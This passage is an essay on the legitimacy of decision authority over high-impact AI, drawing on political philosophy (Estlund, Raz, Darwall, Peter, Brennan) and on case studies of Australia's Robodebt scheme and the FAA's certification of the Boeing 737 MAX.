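# Who may decide about high-impact AI: knowledge, evidence, conflicts of interest and representation

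## Why knowledge does not give the right to decide, and the right to decide does not give knowledge

A high-impact AI system is an AI or automated system whose use or failure can seriously affect many people, including people who never chose to use it. Software that calculates benefit payments and a general-purpose model that millions of people consult can both be high-impact. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), United States federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

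Somebody has to decide whether a high-impact AI system goes into use, within what limits, and when its use must stop. Decision authority is the recognised right to make such decisions in a way that binds other people. Legislatures, ministers, regulators, courts and company boards each have some of this authority over AI. Experts and panels of ordinary citizens advise them, and sometimes press for a share of that authority.

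People easily confuse two qualifications for deciding about high-impact AI: knowledge of how the system works, and democratic authorisation, which is a mandate that traces back to the public through elections, legislation or lawful appointment. Having one does not give a person the other. An engineer who can predict how a model will fail does not gain the right to decide whether the public should live with the failure, and winning an election does not teach a minister how the model works.

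Much writing on AI governance covers only which arrangements produce good results, not who has the right to decide. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that legitimate governance needs at least a democratic minimum as well as good results, and that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. But a democratic minimum leaves many questions open, including what the people who hold the mandate have to know.

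To properly hold decision authority over a high-impact AI system, a body needs competence, access to evidence, control of conflicts of interest, and representation of affected people in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. This analytic list draws on several literatures and is not an established standard. The reasons for it start in an older debate among political philosophers over whether the wise should rule.

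### The expert/boss fallacy

The American philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the inference from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that in a life-and-death medical decision, hardly anything could be more foolish than holding a vote. But the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens never consented to the government that rules them. Anyone who wants to rest political authority on expertise therefore needs some other link between knowing best and having the right to rule.

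Estlund thinks that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others do. But he argues that others may reasonably deny that these people are the experts. In his example, one religion is true and its teachings settle what the law should be. If knowledge gave a right to rule, the religion's followers could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted them, including people who had no way of seeing their mistake.

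A justification for power over people has to be acceptable to all of them except those whose points of view Estlund calls disqualified, such as someone who believes his own race has a right to rule the others. A qualified point of view can defeat a justification even if that view is mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this test to proposals for giving economists or college graduates more votes. Even if the favoured group does know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, which defeats the group's claim to authority over them.

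Suppose a company's safety team understands better than anyone else whether the company's model is dangerous. A citizen could still reasonably doubt the team's judgment, because the company pays its members' salaries, researchers elsewhere disagree with them, and she cannot see their data. Even if she is wrong about the model, she may have a reasonable objection to their deciding for her.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "Because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that a test of general acceptability comes very close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The first objection does little damage to Estlund's case for democracy, which does not rest on numbers. The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss, because the test's result depends almost entirely on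 which points of view count as qualified, and Estlund deliberately leaves that list unfinished. *Estlund on Epistocracy* makes a related complaint, that his argument rules out some forms of rule by the knowledgeable (epistocracy) but not others.

Another argument supports his conclusion without relying on the acceptability test. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can only be a remedy for the unreliability of the people who obey her. It works only if obeying her does not leave them with much the same difficulty. Someone who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one may be just as bad at telling a real expert from a confident impostor, and a policy of obedience would then only shift the problem to choosing whom to obey. This seems the stronger argument in the case of AI, where credentials are new and the recognised experts disagree in public.

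### Raz, Darwall and Peter on authority

Estlund shows at most that expertise is not enough to make authority legitimate. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall disagree about whether expertise is part of what makes it legitimate.

Raz begins, in *The Problem of Authority*, by asking how anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers that authority is a service. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, sets out Raz's central claim, the normal justification thesis. The normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would act better on the reasons she already has by treating A's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons herself. Such a directive gives B a pre-emptive reason, which replaces at least some of her own reasons rather than just being added to them. Traffic law is the standard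 example. Drivers already have reason to avoid collisions, and they do better by keeping to the side of the road that the legislature chooses than by each working out which side is best.

Darwall offers a counterexample. He has good reason to save for retirement, and a financial expert knows far better than he does how to do it. Even if he would do best by treating her instructions as orders, she can only advise him and has no right to his obedience.

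Raz agrees that the adviser has no practical authority but denies that this hurts his thesis. Once she has named the right fund and Darwall believes her, he knows what she knows on that point, so following her orders could not improve his choice. McBride finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that the thesis does not establish authority where the instruction itself leaves both parties equally informed. The second is that A's superior knowledge gives A authority over B only if B can know that A knows better. McBride does not say whether the reply succeeds. The second principle matters here because it rules out authority for any body whose competence outsiders cannot check, however competent it is.

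Darwall argues against Raz that doing better by obeying is a reason "of the wrong kind" for authority (*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*). In his view, legitimate authority arises from a relation in which people can hold one another to account, and a government can have it because a democratic process gives that relation an institutional form. Other critics focus on how Raz's account applies to democracy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of the results cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise concludes that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

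Fabienne Peter's *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019) distinguishes three positions on whether experts should be in charge: expertise might be sufficient for legitimate authority, necessary but not sufficient, or neither. Raz and Darwall both reject sufficiency, so on Peter's reading they disagree about necessity. Raz holds that legitimate authority requires expertise along with other considerations, such as a need for coordination, while Darwall holds that it does not require expertise.

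Peter's own position draws on each of them. Against Darwall, she argues that expertise can be a basis for authority. Because people hold themselves accountable for what they believe, she reasons, they can also hold themselves accountable to truths about what they ought to do. She distinguishes a command from advice by whether the directive activates a reason that people already had. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing activates the driver's standing reason to stop, and a law that names a side of the road activates every driver's reason to coordinate. The retirement adviser activates no such reason. Peter holds that authority is legitimate when there is real expertise and the directive activates a reason of this kind.

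Getting a good result by luck does not make someone's authority legitimate. In one of her examples, a flight attendant panics during an evacuation and yells random instructions that happen to get everybody out. He briefly has power over the passengers but no legitimate authority, because he neither knows what he is doing nor defers to anyone who does.

Peter disagrees with Raz that legitimate authority requires expertise. In politics, expertise "tends to run out rather quickly", since decisions about climate or abortion depend on facts that are hard to establish and on values that people dispute. If expertise were necessary, every directive in such a field would be illegitimate, which she finds absurd. She argues that legitimacy must then depend on mutual accountability, since people who cannot agree on who is right can still appoint an arbitrator and hold one another to the result. She concludes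 that authority is illegitimate if it claims expertise it does not have or ignores expertise it could have used.

She does not say how to tell when a question goes beyond what experts can settle, and for AI that is a large gap. A developer may think the tests have settled whether a model is safe, while a critic thinks tests cannot settle it. They disagree about where expertise ends, and someone has to decide that too.

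### A right to competent decisions

A right to decide does not supply the knowledge to decide well. The philosopher Jason Brennan gives the most aggressive version of this argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He writes that it would be wrong to force an innocent person to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon, and no better to force her to submit to incompetent political decisions.

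Brennan builds his case on juries. One jury convicts without paying attention to the trial, another convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that no government should enforce these verdicts, even if the jurors happened to reach the right answer or had judged many other cases well, because the defendant's life depends on this one. From these cases he derives the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to use force to take people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, when the decision is made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body or in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

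The principle covers police officers, bureaucrats, ministers and judges. Brennan extends it to voters and concludes that some exam of basic political knowledge should replace universal suffrage. He believes he avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be.

Democrats have several replies. Estlund argues that reasonable people will never agree on where competence begins, and that those who pass an exam may share hidden biases that outweigh their knowledge. Brennan concedes this for the sake of argument but answers that voting-age laws have the same defect, since no birthday marks the start of competence, yet hardly anyone finds those laws monstrous. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) adds that an exam cannot detect whether someone is motivated to vote morally. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*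 accepts that elections should meet a standard of competence, but assigns much of the responsibility to political parties, because voters can easily choose well enough if parties offer sound programmes. Brennan himself admits that a party in power might rig the exam, and that nobody knows whether the results would be better.

Other replies appeal to equality. Thomas Christiano holds that a person who disregards a democratic law treats himself "like a god or the others like children", a passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) quotes and disputes. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends a similar idea, that a law everyone had an equal say in making binds people because disobeying it fails to respect that equality.

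Under some conditions, voting can itself produce knowledge. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to pick the right one of two answers, the majority of a large enough group is almost sure to be right. Estlund gives the example of 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time and says their majority is almost certain to be right. By the binomial distribution, it would be right only about 73% of the time, and reaching 98% takes some 10,000 such voters. Estlund does not rely on the theorem, however. Many political choices have more than two options, and people who share a systematic error can do worse than chance. A population with no experience of a certain kind of AI system could easily share such an error.

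Estlund's own defence of democracy is more modest, and it also uses the example of a jury. Within limits, a jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation give trials some tendency to find the truth. Democratic laws bind in the same way if the procedure that produces them does better than chance and as well as any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. Estlund argues that fairness alone would not be enough, since a coin toss is perfectly fair but nobody would accept being governed by one.

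These replies seriously weaken the case for a voter exam but barely affect the rest of Brennan's principle, because they support the equal standing of citizens as voters. Citizenship alone gives no one a claim to run an aviation regulator or an AI safety office, and governments already require qualifications for such posts. Estlund's account even supports the principle for these posts, because a jury that refused to hear the evidence would lose the feature that makes its verdicts binding. One can therefore reject epistocracy and still hold that people are entitled to competence from whoever decides about a high-impact AI system on their behalf.

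Courts have long faced this difficulty. While the United States Supreme Court deliberated over *Chevron*, a 1984 case that involved technical arguments about emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo, who recounts this, calls the underlying problem the capability-accountability trap. A government needs experts to handle complex technology, but the more it relies on them, the less courts, legislators and voters can follow what it does. The Court has recently moved the other way. In 2024 it ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law, and on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. In Caputo's view, these rulings make it clearer who is responsible for a decision but weaken the expertise behind it. Knowing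 who is responsible also does not by itself enable people to follow the reasons for a decision. Caputo promotes his own remedy, AI tools that help overseers read the record, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

### Why facts and values do not separate cleanly

Decisions about high-impact AI cannot be divided completely between experts who establish the facts and representatives of the public who weigh the values. This division is a sensible first approximation, but two arguments from the philosophy and politics of science show its limits.

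In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term trans-science for questions that have the form of scientific questions but that science cannot answer. His best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Testing directly whether a dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would take about eight billion mice. The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident cannot be measured directly either, because nobody can run enough reactors for long enough to count the accidents. Experts can offer informed judgements on such questions, but those judgements rest partly on extrapolation, and equally informed people will extrapolate differently. Questions about the likelihood of rare and severe failures in a new AI system are often trans-scientific too.

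The argument from inductive risk also applies where evidence is plentiful. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner observed in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. One should demand far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

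Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner had anticipated this argument. A scientist who reports a probability of 2% is still accepting a claim, and has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), identified further choices earlier in the research. Pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin had to classify borderline growths as malignant or not. They risked prompting needless regulation if they tended to call doubtful cases malignant, and missing cancers if they tended not to. AI evaluation involves many similar judgments. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to choose how many attempts to allow, how much help to give it, and whether getting halfway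 counts.

Jeffrey's proposal still has some merit, since a probability reported with its uncertainties is much easier to check than a bare verdict of "safe". But it cannot remove the value judgements from the number, so these have to be visible to the people who will use it.

### A worked example

Suppose that an expert puts the chance that a new system will cause serious harm at 2%. Call the size of the harm H and the cost of delaying a system that would have turned out safe D, and measure both on the same scale. If the system goes ahead, the expected loss is the chance of harm, p, times H. If the system stops, the loss is D, and it falls only in the cases where no harm would have occurred, so the expected loss is (1 − p) times D. Stopping is the better choice when

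p × H > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + H).

The threshold depends only on how bad the harm is in comparison with the delay.

| Harm compared with delay | Threshold for stopping | Decision when the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as bad | about 1% | stop |
| 49 times as bad | 2% | either |
| 20 times as bad | about 4.8% | go ahead |

Two people can accept an expert's estimate of a 2% chance of harm and still reach opposite decisions. One favours delay because she thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, and the other favours going ahead because he thinks it would be 20 times as bad. The expert's training doesn't equip her to settle which of them is right. She can describe the harm, estimate how many people it would reach and explain what they would lose through the delay, but her view of how much suffering should count against how much forgone benefit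 is one opinion among many. If she reports "unsafe" instead of "2%", she has decided for everyone else how to weigh the harm against the delay, without saying so.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that the right to decide brings knowledge. A legislature may have the right to set the ratio at 100, but its 1% threshold will not protect people if the estimate it uses is wrong.

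The formula treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a certain but proportionally smaller loss, though many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the risk of catastrophe. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. Both choices are again value judgements, and an expert in machine learning has no special claim to make them.

### Four conditions and six questions

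Each of the four conditions addresses one way this decision can go wrong. With the ratio still at 100, the threshold is about 1%, and we assume the true chance of harm is 2%.

If a careless test of the system yields an estimate of 0.5%, a body that cannot recognise a careless test will approve the system. Such a body lacks competence, which is the ability to judge the technical questions a decision depends on, or to find and test the judgement of people who can. The second ability matters because few public bodies will ever employ the best engineers in a field. They can still learn to ask who obtained an estimate, how they obtained it, and what would have changed it.

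Even a fully competent body makes the same mistake if it reads only a developer's summary that leaves out the failed trials. Evidence access is the power to see and check the relevant facts first-hand, and not only what the overseen party chooses to report. Raz's requirement that people be able to know that an authority knows better also supports evidence access, since a body that took the facts on trust can give them little evidence that it knows better.

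Conflicts of interest can also distort an estimate. A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or institutional interest that could bias someone who is supposed to judge impartially. A reviewer who will profit from the launch has a motive to choose 0.5% when the evidence supports anything from 0.5% to 3%. Because of inductive risk, the reviewer can reach that figure through many small judgments without stating anything false. The bias can also work against the developer. An agency that is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for any benefit has a motive to exaggerate H.

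Representation affects the ratio of harm to delay. Affected interests are those of everyone a decision makes better or worse off, and a person's stakes are how much it changes her interests compared with the alternatives. Suppose that nine tenths of the harm would fall on people whom nobody on the deciding body represents, and that its members count only the remaining tenth. By their count, the harm is 10 times as bad as the delay, so the threshold rises to about 9% and they approve a system with a 2% chance of serious harm. Leaving out patients who are waiting for a useful medical system would distort the decision the other way, by understating the harm from delay (D). Democratic theorists have proposed that a person should have a say if and only if a decision affects her interests (the all-affected principle), and that power over the decision should be in proportion to people's stakes (the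 proportionality principle).

The four conditions matter only if the body is also authorised and has the power to bind. Impartial, well-informed experts who appointed themselves to decide would commit the expert/boss fallacy. Without the power to bind, the body would be like Darwall's retirement adviser, whose client is free to ignore even correct advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things that ordinary talk of authority combines: being justified in issuing and enforcing directives, having the power to impose duties through them, and having a claim-right to rule that corresponds to those duties. A body can have one of these without the others. For example, a company can obey a panel out of habit for years without owing it obedience, and a regulator can have statutory powers that it never dares to use.

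The conditions come in degrees, and they can pull against each other. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models best work for the companies that build them, or did until recently, so a strict rule on conflicts will cost a body some competence. Seating every affected group may produce a panel on which few members can read a test report. It helps, then, to examine real bodies one condition at a time, and six questions are enough to do it:

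1. Who authorised the body to decide?
2. What did it know, or whose knowledge could it find and test?
3. What could it inspect for itself?
4. Who could pay or dismiss its members?
5. Whom did it represent, and how did that compare with who stood to gain or lose?
6. Was its decision binding?

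## Robodebt: an elected government and a calculation that was wrong

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. A Cabinet committee of elected ministers approved the scheme. But the calculation gave wrong answers for people whose earnings varied, and the law did not allow the government to base debts on it.

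A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), took evidence from the ministers and officials involved. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, officials considered AI, heard that the data might not be good enough for it, and settled on rigid business rules. Anyone with a calculator could have checked the method, yet the government missed the fault. Governments therefore have little reason to expect that they will notice faults in models that even the engineers who built them cannot fully explain.

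### How income averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits fall as a recipient's earnings rise. The Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a while gets help during that time. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported wages to the tax office, but only had to give a total for a period that could be as long as the whole financial year.

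Under Robodebt, a computer compared the two records, and the department asked recipients to explain any difference online. If a recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. For any fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to have reduced the recipient's benefit, the department claimed it had overpaid them.

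Suppose that someone draws benefits for 13 fortnights with no income, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next 13. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. If she may earn A$150 before her benefit falls (the free area), and it then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar (the taper), the claim is

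0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 for each benefit fortnight, and 13 × 425 = A$5,525 in total.

She owes nothing, but the bill comes to A$6,077.50 with the 10% penalty that the department could add. This simplified example uses round numbers for the free area and taper. The real rates varied between payments and over time.

If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$2,000 in each working fortnight and produced no debt. It would also have produced none if she had earned and reported a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The method worked for people with regular earnings but failed for those who moved in and out of work, as many people on benefits do. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford called the method "completely flawed" for this reason (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

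Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts they had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the commission's report. That percentage does not measure how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

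### What officials told ministers

The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services, who were under pressure to find savings. In a June 2014 minute, they wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a section of the Act that permits averaging. The commission called this a complete misunderstanding because the section applies only in the circumstances it lists.

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Late in 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff warned that the amounts might be wrong. In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a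 draft briefing for ministers.

After further objections, the final briefing did state that Social Services thought legislation was necessary, though a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February 2015 and agreed that the two departments should work on the legal changes.

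By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

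The royal commission judged each minister by what they had seen. It concluded that Marise Payne, the minister for human services, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. Morrison had signed a briefing that contradicted that assurance. The commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask about the contradiction. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was established practice. Christian Porter, who later became minister for social services, knew by early 2017 that the scheme averaged incomes. The commission thought he should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held.

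### How the burden of proof fell on recipients

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. It used to pick out the 20,000 or so files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. Staff seldom averaged income, and usually did so when the recipient agreed that her earnings had been regular.

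Robodebt made recipients do the investigating. The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and it asked people to account for wages they had earned up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

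In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Many were no longer on benefits and might have moved house. The department still launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. People who logged on and confirmed a correct annual total got no warning that the system would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not easily find the mistake.

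The department took money from people's current benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after others. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. Officials sometimes reviewed the individual case, but neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response to these deaths.

### What the Ombudsman and the tribunal did

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began to examine Robodebt. Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case for it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him that Human Services had since addressed its concerns by letting recipients correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the proposal had always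 let recipients do that.

The explanation was also illogical, because a figure does not become evidence when someone is given a chance to correct it and fails to reply. But in his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman decided not to question the legal basis of averaging and concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was legal.

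In several cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside debts because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept using averaging elsewhere. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and the first-level decisions were not public. In August 2018 an outside law firm also told Social Services, in draft advice, that averaging was impermissible. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

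Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

### Refunds, settlements and the corruption inquiry

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, and the settlement paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022. The recipients appealed in 2024, after the royal commission had revealed how much officials had known.

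The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put its total value at A$548.5 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The lawyers running it expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Refunds and compensation together come to about A$1.33 billion.

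Holding individuals to account has taken almost as long. In a sealed chapter of its report, the royal commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption body's head had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six but mishandled it. A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

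Her report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two people. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

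### Answers to the six questions

**Who authorised the body to decide?** The governing Coalition won the 2013 election on a platform that included budget control and debt reduction, and its 2016 election commitments included plans to expand the scheme. Few automated systems have had a clearer democratic mandate, but that mandate was to administer the Social Security Act and gave ministers no power to ignore the Act.

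The Cabinet committee knew how much money the scheme was supposed to save, but most of its members did not know how the scheme would calculate debts or that government lawyers doubted its legality.

The committee could have inspected almost everything, because the departments that held the legal advice and the 2014 comparison answered to its own members. It relied instead on a description by officials who wanted the proposal to succeed.

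**Who could pay or dismiss its members?** Voters could remove the ministers, but not for a mistake they did not know about. The officials' careers depended partly on pleasing ministers who wanted savings, and one official told the commission about the fear of delivering bad news. The lawyers who assessed the scheme worked for the departments that ran it.

**Whom did it represent?** Recipients could vote, but they were a minority. They bore nearly all the harm, while the expected savings would go to taxpayers in general. Officials consulted no outside welfare organisations while designing the scheme. When the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister in December 2016, he fixed some practical problems but kept averaging and the reversed burden of proof.

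The government's decision was binding in practice because the department could take money without going to court first. The Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the tribunal could overturn only the debts that people appealed.

### Was the failure one of honesty?

Officials knew enough to stop Robodebt, so the scheme arguably failed because people lied, not because they lacked competence. Much of the evidence supports this. Social Services had sound legal advice, Human Services had its own test results, and someone must have taken averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns major responsibility to heads of in-house legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and to senior leaders who did not seek independent advice. Dishonesty also best explains why the scheme survived the Ombudsman's investigation.

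It does not explain everything, however. The two compliance officials who developed the idea were not lawyers and had misread the Act, and the royal commission could not conclude that they intended to mislead Cabinet. By early January 2017, a year and a half after it began using averaging in this way on a large scale, Human Services had not obtained its own legal advice on the practice. The royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She had described her silence as an oversight. But the anti-corruption body, applying a statutory definition of corruption, did not find her conduct corrupt.

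Officials knew things that the deciding ministers did not, but competence includes the ability to test other people's judgement. The officials' dishonesty was effective partly because the people they misled asked too few questions. A minister did not need to be an expert in welfare law to ask how a department that had checked 20,000 files a year would get through 866,857 without changing how it calculated debts. The Ombudsman also accepted an explanation that he could have seen was illogical.

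Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations would make such deception harder. They include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, creating a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, publishing the rules behind automated decisions, and giving some body the power to audit them. The anti-corruption body says the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. Progress on openness about automation has been slower. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that in October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

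Complete honesty alone would not have fixed the scheme either. Ministers who knew that averaging was unlawful could have asked Parliament to legalise it retrospectively. The royal commission expected such a bill to meet strong opposition. But if it had passed, the woman in the example would have lawfully owed A$5,525 for months in which she earned nothing.

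## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's knowledge

The ministers who approved Robodebt had little expertise of their own and did not test what officials told them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, has its own engineers and test pilots, and must certify the design of any new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft that dates from 1967. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

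In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software, not machine learning. Years earlier, Boeing employees had pointed out the weaknesses that contributed to the crashes, and some of those employees were checking the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

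### Why Boeing employees worked for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private parties. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it delegates this work to a manufacturer, whose own employees then judge on the FAA's behalf whether its designs meet FAA rules.

The arrangement exists mainly because the manufacturer has the expertise. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control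 system, report finds* reports that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42 staff in the same office.

The FAA first let Boeing's delegated employees accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and it delegated more as the project went on. It originally kept the safety documents that covered MCAS for itself but later delegated those too.

Delegated employees could not freely discuss their doubts with the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle a problem inside the company's delegated organisation first. They could contact an FAA engineer directly to clarify a documented method, but then had to summarise the conversation for that organisation.

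### What MCAS did and how it changed

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Without a correction, it might not have met the FAA's handling requirements. MCAS made the correction without a command from the pilot, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had brought it back up.

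Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

One of the two managers was Michael Teal, the chief project engineer. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure interviewed him for their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He told them that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. So even within Boeing, the people who understood MCAS did not make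 the decisions about it.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

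In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. They noted in their minutes that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that he told the FAA the reasons for it.

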